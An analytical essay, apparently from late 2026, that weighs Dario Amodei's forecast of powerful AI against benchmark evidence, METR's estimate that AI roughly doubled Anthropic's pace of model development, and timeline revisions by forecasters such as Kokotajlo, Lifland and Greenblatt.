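Tests may exaggerate AI progress. Hong and colleagues give three reasons why test scores have outpaced AI's economic effects. Designers often choose questions to separate new models from old ones rather than to compare models with people, and they prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train their models for the test, as a school might drill its pupils for the SAT. Scores on such tests could therefore rise steadily while models improve much more slowly at work that no program can grade.

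Amodei replied that training on checkable tasks already improves models substantially at other tasks. Patel answered that if the skills really carried over, Amodei would have no reason to separate the two kinds of task in his forecast. He added that people don't need a checkable reward to get better at something. Amodei said it was a matter of degree, and that the separation only explained his last few per cent of doubt.

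The results from autumn 2026 partly support Amodei. Anthropic's models improved sharply on Epoch AI's real tasks within a month, but Hong found no such gain for OpenAI's. If general ability carried over reliably to ungraded work, two models with the same index score should not differ so much on it. Skills seem to carry over when a company works to make them do so, which makes the process slower and less certain than his comparison with GPT-2 implies.

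Even tests meant to reflect valuable work can favour areas where AI is strong. Kan and colleagues left government and real estate out of their 11 fields because they wanted to track the areas where leading models would have the most impact. That makes sense for customers choosing a model, but the omitted fields matter as much as the included ones for a forecast about "essentially everything".

### Learning on the job

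Another objection is that scaling improves the wrong thing. Patel put a version of this objection to Amodei, based on the views of Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. On this view, a system that learned as people do would not need billions of dollars of data and specially built practice environments to learn to use Excel or a web browser. Developers have to build in such skills one at a time, which suggests that the models lack the basic human ability to learn, and more compute won't supply it.

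Amodei granted that there is "a genuine puzzle" in why models train on trillions of tokens, more than any human reads. But he thinks it is wrong to compare training with a person's education, because a human brain starts with structure that evolution provided, whereas a model starts from random numbers. Training therefore has to do some of what evolution did for humans, as well as what learning does. He thinks learning on the job is closer to what a model does with the text it is given, its context, which can be a million tokens long. He said it would take him days or weeks to read that much.

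A million tokens is still small compared with an employee's experience. By Epoch AI's estimate of how fast people think, someone who works eight hours a day for six months thinks the equivalent of about 30 million tokens. An employee forgets most of this and keeps what is useful, but a model has to fit everything it needs into its context or into notes. Patel added that contexts had grown from about 2,000 to 128,000 tokens between 2020 and 2023 but had not grown much since. He also said that people noticed models getting worse with very long contexts. Amodei called this an engineering problem. A model may do badly with long contexts because its developer trained it on shorter ones, and long contexts take up a lot of memory on the chips.

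His best evidence is programming. He said few people complain that Claude lacks a year's experience at their company, because it can read the company's code and learn in minutes what would take a new engineer months. Patel replied that programming is unusual because a codebase records nearly everything an engineer needs to know, while his video editors' knowledge of his taste isn't written down. Epoch AI's tests support Patel, since Fable 5.1 designed a poor graph despite having many examples of the house style. Fable 5.2 did better overall, so the weakness may be shrinking, but a higher average score does not show that a model learns from its mistakes over months.

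Amodei also points out that critics once said models could handle grammar but not meaning, and later that they couldn't reason, and that larger models overcame each supposed barrier. This is a good reason to doubt anyone who is certain that a new barrier is permanent, but a weaker reason to be confident about a date, because overcoming a barrier can still take five years. Amodei admitted that some barriers are real, such as the need for data, and that continual learning might be one of them.

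### The physical world

Some researchers, most prominently the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that systems trained mainly on text lack a working model of the physical world, the kind a child uses to guess which way a stack of blocks will fall. To direct experiments and design equipment, powerful AI must be able to predict how objects will behave, even though it has no body and doesn't need to be good at physical tasks like folding laundry.

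Patel asked Amodei whether robotics would follow quickly once the country of geniuses existed. Amodei thought it would, perhaps a year or two later. He thought models would not have to learn to control robots the way humans learn. They might learn by practising on many video games and simulated machines, or from experience with computer screens, just as they learned other skills from broad training.

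The evidence since then is mixed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports "substantial progress on robotics evaluations" and three working electronic devices that the models designed from scratch during testing. A working device is better evidence than a test score, since a circuit fails if its designer has misunderstood the physics. But engineers have documented the rules of circuits in great detail, so the devices are weaker evidence about tasks without such documentation, like building a child's block tower. Misreading pictures also caused most of the models' mistakes on the easy questions that Google's researchers wrote. Scaling has clearly improved how models handle the physical world, but it has improved their mathematics much faster.

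## The argument from AI that builds better AI

Amodei's other argument is that AI itself, along with computing power, now speeds up AI development. He argued in January that because AI writes so much of Anthropic's code, it is already "substantially accelerating" work on the next models, which will in turn speed up work on the generation after them. He thought this feedback loop was "gathering steam month by month" and could lead, within one to two years, to AI that builds its successor alone.

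This argument combines two claims, one about how much AI speeds up research and another about whether it can do research on its own. Either could be true without the other. AI could double the pace of research while people still made every important decision, and an AI that did research alone might work no faster than the people it replaced.

### What AI does at each step

To build a new model, a company's staff go through roughly these steps, many of them several times:

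1. They think of possible improvements, such as a new kind of training task, and choose which to pursue.
2. They write the code needed to try them.
3. They run experiments, usually on small models, and interpret the results.
4. They put the ideas that worked into a large training run and fix whatever breaks along the way.
5. They evaluate the finished model and decide what to improve next.

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Before Claude Code launched in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, gives a higher figure, but Anthropic's own is safer to use. Many of the company's staff believe that Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and is now about as good. The quality of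 AI-written code may be lower outside Anthropic. METR's *Notes* reports that open-source maintainers would reject roughly half of recent AI agents' changes that pass a standard benchmark's tests.

AI is also very good at running experiments towards a goal that someone else has set. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

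In another experiment, Anthropic left more to the agents, asking them to find out whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored them by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

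AI has the furthest to go in choosing what to work on. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the human's 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. The increase is some evidence that the judgment of Anthropic's models is improving, but the scores are poor evidence that Claude has better judgment than a researcher, because Anthropic picked moments at which the human had chosen badly.

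Large training runs and evaluation fall somewhere in between. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, Claude took about two hours to find the cause, which would normally have taken two to three days. But METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed for them in November.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a single index of how much of this work AI does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages for July, and Claude rated each kind of task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a general request while people supervised. Claude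 at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously. The ratings would be more convincing if someone other than Claude had made them, but lenient grading alone would not explain such a large rise in six months unless the grading itself changed.

### Why faster coding is not equally faster progress

The share of code that AI writes is a bad measure of acceleration because coding is only part of the job. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest as it was, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

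1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Amdahl's law applies to kinds of work as well as to numbers of workers. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI speeds up 80 hours of that work tenfold. Those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 hours, about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the 80 hours shrank to nothing, the project would be only 5 times as fast.

Dubach (2026) puts writing code at 25–35% of ordinary software work. Doubling the speed of coding would then make the work as a whole 14–21% faster, and instant coding would make it 33–54% faster. This may be why Amodei could tell Patel in February both that AI was writing 90% of the code at some companies and that coding models had sped up work by only 15–20%.

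The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they don't. When code takes less effort to write, they write code that wouldn't have been worth the effort before. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent four years on it, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time. More code also means more to check, and Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

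For the same reason, Anthropic's code output has probably risen more than its engineers' productivity. Its typical engineer added 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that, on standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in code still implies that coding agents alone make a researcher more than twice as productive.

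### Studies of programmers

METR ran a controlled experiment in early 2025 to measure how much AI helps software developers. The abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes 16 experienced developers doing 246 tasks on mature projects, where they had worked for five years on average. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. With AI they took 19% longer, yet they believed it had made them 20% faster. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown itself is now only of historical interest, but their misjudgment is still a reason to be wary of self-reports.

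METR started a follow-up study in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools, but the popularity of AI made the results unreliable. METR (2026) explained in February that more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Some participants held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so the raw data probably understated the speedup. Many also ran several agents at once, so the hours spent on one task no longer measured how much they got done.

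METR believed that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*). Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warned readers about posts saying the new study had found an 18% boost, which METR had not claimed. There is therefore no reliable controlled measurement of AI's effect on programmers' productivity in 2026.

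In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside assessment, estimated that AI tools at OpenAI and Anthropic were as useful as having engineers work 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year. Project output and engineering speed are different quantities, but the wide gap between the estimates and the mistaken self-reports of 2025 are good reasons to look for evidence that does not depend on how productive people feel.

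### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

One can instead measure the models' capabilities. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes internal tests. Its models' scores rose in a nearly straight line until Mythos Preview in April 2026, which scored about 8 points higher than a model released two months earlier. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months, according to *Over eight months of progress in two*. The estimated acceleration depends on where one assumes the trend changed, because a single outstanding model at the end of a short line can greatly change the slope. If the trend changed at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.9-fold. If it changed one model later, growth rose 4.3-fold.

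It was also unclear whether AI had caused the jump. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not enough to explain Mythos. In an Anthropic survey of 18 researchers, only one thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist.

Anthropic relied on a similar survey in its February 2026 risk report, which assessed the risk of its models automating research. Anthropic called the risk very low because Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of its autonomy tests, so this judgment rested mainly on 16 employees' answers. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

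In the public version of its next risk report, in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version that METR had read. The private version's central estimate was a speedup of just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 "seems plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

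The fullest measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* for the Associated Press, incorrectly described the comparison as being with a year earlier. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

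METR measured speed by the slope of Anthropic's index. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the baseline period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the estimate for Anthropic alone might be higher because the company's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR settled on "around twice", but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

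The index covers well-specified tasks that a program or a model can grade, so the models may be improving more slowly at messier work. They also score close to the maximum on many of the tests. Mowshowitz (2026) supports the finding in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noting that the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added recent models that Anthropic uses internally. With only the public models, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace had otherwise not changed.

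METR was less sure why progress had sped up than by how much. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models seemed to drive an earlier acceleration on three of four measures. They probably explain little of the current one, because they appeared in September 2024, early in METR's baseline period, so most of their effect should already be included in the slower rate.

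Readers cannot check the 80% because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety research and making models more capable. METR took no payment apart from free use of Claude, and disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. The evidence for acceleration is therefore good, but readers have to take part of it on trust, along with most of the evidence that AI caused the acceleration.

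| Figure | What it measures | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | Lines of code per engineer, compared with 2024 | 8 |
| Anthropic's poll, March 2026 | Output that staff think they produce, compared with no AI | 4 |
| *My picture of the present in AI* | Speed at engineering tasks | 1.6 |
| METR, November 2026 | Rate at which Anthropic's models improve on its index | 1.9 |
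| METR, November 2026 | The same, with models from all developers | 1.4 |

### Ideas need chips

Lines of code rose much more than the rate of progress did, partly because coding is only one of several steps in research and partly because researchers need computing power to find out which ideas work. Suppose a company sets aside 10,000 chips for experiments, and each experiment occupies 100 of them for a week. It can run 100 experiments a week whether its researchers have 100 ideas or 100,000. AI can relieve the shortage by choosing better experiments, stopping hopeless ones early, or making the code run faster. Claude made code run at 52 times its original speed in the test, but a company's main training code has far less waste to remove than a test exercise because experts have already spent years on it.

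Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used METR's result to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve through more training compute and better methods. If each normally contributes one unit of progress a year, and compute still contributes one, better methods must contribute three to double the total from two to four. Research on methods must therefore go three times as fast, or somewhat less if methods normally contribute more than half of progress. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

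Better methods come from researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of their product. With compute unchanged, making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She compares having ten times the labour to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

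Anthropic's automation index suggests a smaller speedup. If, in August, the 26% of work that Claude led took people no time, the 64% on which it collaborated went three times as fast, and the remaining 10% did not change, research work would have been 1 / (0.10 + 0.64/3), or about 3.2, times as fast. By Cotra's method, that would make overall progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The threefold figure is a guess, and Anthropic's models have improved since August. Still, a tenfold speedup would require AI to have removed nearly all human effort from at least nine-tenths of the work, which is hard to reconcile with Claude leading only about a quarter of it. Either researchers' labour contributes more to progress than Cotra assumes, or AI contributed less to the acceleration than METR guessed.

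### Whether the loop speeds up or fades

The loop will not necessarily keep accelerating once it has started. Each new model makes research faster, but each further improvement is also harder to find, so progress accelerates only if the speedup is greater than the increase in difficulty. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months. If every generation makes research 1.5 times as fast while the next improvement takes 1.2 times as much work, the second generation takes 9.6 months and the third 7.7. If research instead becomes 1.2 times as fast while the work grows 1.5 times, the second takes 15 months and the third almost 19, even though AI is still speeding up the research.

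Nobody has measured these two numbers well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck in compute, data or anything else that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further over the next year. But Anthropic removed the details of that analysis too. Cotra argues that keeping up the doubled pace takes an ever larger boost from AI, since the number of human researchers grows no faster than before. Even a steady factor of 1.9 would therefore be a sign that AI's contribution was growing.

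Limited compute could also weaken the loop. Epoch AI expects the growth of computing capacity to slow, and if experiments became the scarcest input, additional AI researchers would add little. Anthropic lists shortages of chips and electricity among the things that could stall progress. It also says that more compute and data may not produce good research judgment, in which case someone would need a new idea. It thinks a stall is unlikely because every ability it can measure has so far followed the same curve. It argues that AI could keep speeding up research even without good judgment, since most progress comes from many small improvements rather than flashes of insight. People would set the directions, which it estimates is a few per cent of the work. If that share were 5%, Amdahl's law would cap the speedup of research work at 20 times, so research could still accelerate a great deal before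 a lack of judgment became the limit.

### Acceleration without autonomy

In September, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement, which he defined as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI", was now the main force behind advances in AI. He was describing the whole field, not only Anthropic. In June, Anthropic had defined the term as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and had written that "We are not there yet". The two statements can both be true, because Amodei's definition requires only acceleration, not autonomy. Someone who read them without the definitions would think that AI had begun building its own successors autonomously over the summer.

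The evidence for acceleration is strongest at Anthropic. OpenAI's research intern suggests that something similar is happening there, but nobody has published a comparable outside measurement of another company, and METR's figure for all developers together is only 1.4. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and she thinks it already has.

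The evidence does not show that AI can build better AI by itself. Claude did none of Anthropic's research autonomously in August. In November, METR understood that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though Anthropic's researchers had described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon. Amodei's range of one to two years puts this milestone between January 2027 and January 2028. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated the automation index and found that Claude might do nearly all of the research by the end of 2027, just inside that window. His extrapolation assumes that the last tasks will be automated as quickly as the first, but the last tasks include choosing what to work on, where AI is weakest. Early 2028 therefore looks more like an optimistic date for full autonomy than a central estimate.

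Powerful AI could still arrive by the forecast date without AI that builds better AI, because the date depends on how fast models improve and not on who improves them. At the trend of 14 points a year, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise from 174 in November 2026 to 200 around September 2028. It would reach 200 around March 2028 if progress across the industry became 1.4 times as fast, and around October 2027 if progress became twice as fast. However, the evidence for the speedup is strongest on tasks that a computer can grade, and the abilities most likely to delay powerful AI are ones that a computer cannot grade.

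## Other forecasts of the same thing

When Amodei published his essay in January 2026, the best-known independent forecasters expected comparable AI several years later than he did. By November, some had moved their forecasts to roughly his date.

### Which threshold each forecast uses

Few of these people forecast powerful AI itself. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses three thresholds of its own, which it defines in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and later posts:

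- An automated coder exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- A superhuman AI researcher exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group usually means this when it writes "AGI".

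Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research placed powerful AI halfway between the scenario's superhuman researcher and an AI that can do any remote job. On that reading, someone who expects an automated coder in 2028 expects powerful AI later, and so disagrees with Amodei even if both mention the same year.

In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025), Greenblatt also turned Amodei's definition into three tests. Powerful AI should be able to do AI research with virtually no human help. In most scientific fields, it should be able to do nearly all the research work that people at a given company can do remotely. It should also be able to do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs, though there might not be enough chips to do them all at once. If AI obviously could not do any of these by the start of July 2027, he wrote, Anthropic's forecast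 of "late 2026 or early 2027" would be wrong. That result would not refute Amodei's January 2026 forecast, which runs to January 2028.

### The authors of "AI 2027"

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described a world in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for this, but gave it even odds only by later dates. The most likely year can come before the even-odds date when a forecaster thinks AI might take a very long time.

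Until early 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the scenario's lead author, put even odds on AGI by 2027. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that he moved that date to 2028 in February 2025 and to the end of 2029 by August. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Amodei's essay appeared while this well-known short forecast was being pushed back.

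Forecasters soon began moving their dates earlier. Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast had been preparing an episode on why experts' dates were moving later when programmers discovered how much Claude Opus 4.5 could do alone. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he noted that nobody seemed to have solved any of the supposed barriers, such as continual learning. As far as he could tell, more computing power and more reinforcement learning had simply worked again.

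In April, Kokotajlo moved his even-odds date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought time horizons were doubling faster. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he now thought an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of one year instead of three. Reaching one year takes 1.6 fewer doublings, or about six months less at his new pace of one doubling every four months.

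By August the group preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) assumes that the speedup minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current speedup at 2, with the excess over one doubling every five months, and thought an automated coder would correspond to a speedup of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Extrapolations from time horizons and from revenue gave similar dates, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the forecasters chose the main inputs to all three.

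The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Their estimates of the chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. This is about the same as Amodei's 50/50 hunch, though their threshold is probably somewhat higher than his.

The main reason was METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. They kept only the model runs that matched METR's estimate, and the median date for a superhuman researcher in those runs was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

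A model that gave such low odds to what METR found may have the wrong structure, so its date of February 2027 deserves less trust than the simpler extrapolations. The forecasters acknowledge that they don't know where the model went wrong, and they rely heavily on one estimate. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup of 1.3, and it says that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the report had several plausible interpretations. If the true figure is near 1.3, there is little reason left for the November revision.

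The group's forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Kokotajlo follows the subject full-time, yet since the start of 2025 his date has moved about two years later and then about two years earlier. Each shift is longer than the one-year window Amodei gave in January.

### What Greenblatt expected to see first

Greenblatt gave powerful AI about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027. His main reason was that, on METR's trend, AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take people 16 hours by the end of 2026, far short of automating all engineering. He thought even that trend might be too optimistic about engineering, because AI often takes more than a year to go from beating decent professionals to beating all of them. After AI automates engineering, he thought powerful AI might take another one to four years, since that AI may not soon automate the rest of AI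 research, and automated research may not quickly produce AI that can do almost anything.

He gave Anthropic credit for making a prediction at all, but complained that it had named no intermediate steps for checking progress. He also pointed out that its public announcement was bolder than the document it sent to the White House, which said powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The same document, however, said that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", meaning before January 2029.

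Greenblatt therefore wrote the missing steps himself. He shortened the timeline of the *AI 2027* scenario to about 60% of its original length and worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027. The task lengths below are for typical engineering tasks inside an AI company, and the speedups are for the company's research engineers.

| Date | What Greenblatt thought the forecast required | What happened |
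|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers 1.8 times as fast; AI does most day-long tasks; people write very little code by hand | Nearly |
| June 2026 | Engineers almost 3 times as fast; AI does most two-week tasks | Not for task length, and probably not for speed |
| September 2026 | Engineers 5 times as fast; AI does most tasks of many months | Not for task length; speed is in dispute |
| October or November 2026 | AI builds huge, easily checked programs from scratch | Roughly, and probably early |
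| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | Not by early December |
| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research | Not yet due |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI | Not yet due |

The March step was nearly met. At the start of April, Greenblatt estimated the speedup at 1.6 in *My picture of the present in AI*. METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours. Greenblatt halves METR's figures because tasks inside companies are messier, which gives six hours, a little less than a working day.

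By June, AI had fallen behind the forecast on the length of tasks it could complete. In early July, Wiblin described the best models as often completing tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours, well short of the 80 hours in two working weeks. The speedup from AI is harder to judge. Anthropic's staff believed they were producing four times as much, but Lifland and colleagues cite a private estimate by Greenblatt of only a 1.7-fold speedup for AI research labour as a whole.

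AI was far short of Greenblatt's September step on task length. METR's November estimate of about a week falls to 20 hours after Greenblatt's halving, and OpenAI's own agents failed more than half of research tasks of two to four hours. But the speed of progress at Anthropic was surprisingly close to what the forecast required. Greenblatt had calculated that engineers working ten times as fast might make AI progress only about 70% faster, and METR's estimates imply that AI had already sped up Anthropic's progress by about that much by October. If both are right, AI had sped up Anthropic's engineers about tenfold, twice what his September step required. That is hard to believe, because Claude was leading only a quarter of the company's work in August. AI may be helping research in ways other than engineering, or METR's estimate may be too high.

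Greenblatt's example of a huge, easily checked program was a compiler for the programming language Rust, rewritten from scratch. AI was near this level months before the step was due. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from April, he mentioned a C compiler that Claude had written almost entirely alone. AI had also done what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on two large software projects he gave it, though the code was poor. When AI can write its own tests, it can keep correcting itself until the program works. He had expected time horizons on such tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, and now thought they were about 20 times as long.

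Stretching Greenblatt's schedule to January 2028, the end of Amodei's window, moves its June 2026 step to early November 2026. AI was still two doublings short of two-week tasks at that point, by Greenblatt's method of halving METR's figure. Two doublings take about seven months at the recent pace, so progress on ordinary engineering tasks was too slow even for the end of Amodei's window, unless it speeds up further. Progress on easily checked tasks was ahead of schedule.

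Greenblatt's own expectations were less accurate than the schedule he wrote for Anthropic. He had expected AI in December 2026 to be about where the schedule put it in March 2026, but it had nearly reached that point by April 2026. He also expected AI companies' revenue to reach about $100 billion a year by May 2027, but OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that figure by July 2026. In April he raised his estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to 26%. He still thought the models had poor judgment in many fields, and that their judgment was improving much more slowly than their ability to carry out tasks.

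### Responses to the January essay

Greenblatt agreed with Amodei that powerful AI could be only two years away. He gave it about a 25% chance of arriving within three years of the essay and about a 50% chance within eight (early 2034). He called the claim that it "cannot possibly" take more than a few years "solidly wrong". He argued that if the length of tasks AI can complete kept growing on trend, AI would be able to do year-long software tasks with 80% reliability in about five years, and that AI was improving more slowly in other fields.

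The same extrapolation now gives an earlier date. The 80% horizon reached three hours in April 2026, and it would have to double about 9.4 more times to reach a working year of about 2,000 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that would happen around February 2029, about three years after the essay instead of five. The calculation now roughly supports Amodei's forecast for software, although Greenblatt's point about other fields still applies.

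Greenblatt also corrected Amodei's claim that AI could barely write a line of code three years earlier. GPT-4 was nearly three years old when Amodei wrote this, and it could write code and do a good deal of elementary mathematics. Greenblatt thought "four years ago" would have been about right. Amodei's date makes progress look about a third faster than it was.

Mowshowitz thought Amodei's forecast was probably too early, and gave powerful AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Because Amodei expected faster progress than most other forecasters did, Mowshowitz thought he should be especially ready to be wrong. He also criticised the essay as too cautious about what would happen after powerful AI arrived. A country of geniuses would immediately start improving AI, robotics and chips, he argued, so it makes little sense to imagine it staying at the same level for years.

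### Company leaders, researchers and expert panels

Other people at AI companies have given dates close to Amodei's, mostly for automating research. In May, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark estimated a more than 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, AI could plausibly build its own successor without people, which he called a "reluctant view" (Clark 2026, *Import AI 455*). His forecast is more cautious than Amodei's essay, which suggested that the same milestone might be only one to two years away. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced an internal goal of automated AI research by March 2028 and warned that the date might be quite wrong. A goal is weaker evidence than a forecast, because companies often set goals they expect to miss.

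According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had both predicted by April 2025 that AGI would arrive within five years. That makes their latest date around early 2030, close to Amodei's. But "AGI" has no agreed definition, so the two men may have meant something easier or harder to achieve than powerful AI.

Researchers outside the companies have tended to expect slower progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium problems was about 2054. OpenAI's agents solved one of the Millennium problems, Navier–Stokes, in September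 2026.

Todd also examined LEAP, a forecasting panel whose members include AI experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) and Todd himself. Most of its forecasters expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that in April. Todd was more optimistic than most and expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The score was 94% by September. Superforecasters underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better.

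Sceptics' predictions fared badly in mathematics too. Todd recalls that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed a July 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as "pure fantasy", and that it turned out to be one of the few to anticipate the breakthroughs. Yann LeCun's objection that language models lack a working model of the physical world is harder to score, because it concerns whether the current approach can succeed and gives no date.

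Most of the same forecasters, however, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by late 2026. Powerful AI has to be good at the ordinary work that drives the economy as well as at benchmark tasks, so the fact that the forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks is only partial evidence that they also expect powerful AI too late.

Todd found that company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too optimistic, and only slightly. When they said something would take six months, it tended to take six to 18 months. If the same ratio held for longer forecasts, Amodei's one to two years would become one to six years, and powerful AI would arrive between January 2027 and January 2032.

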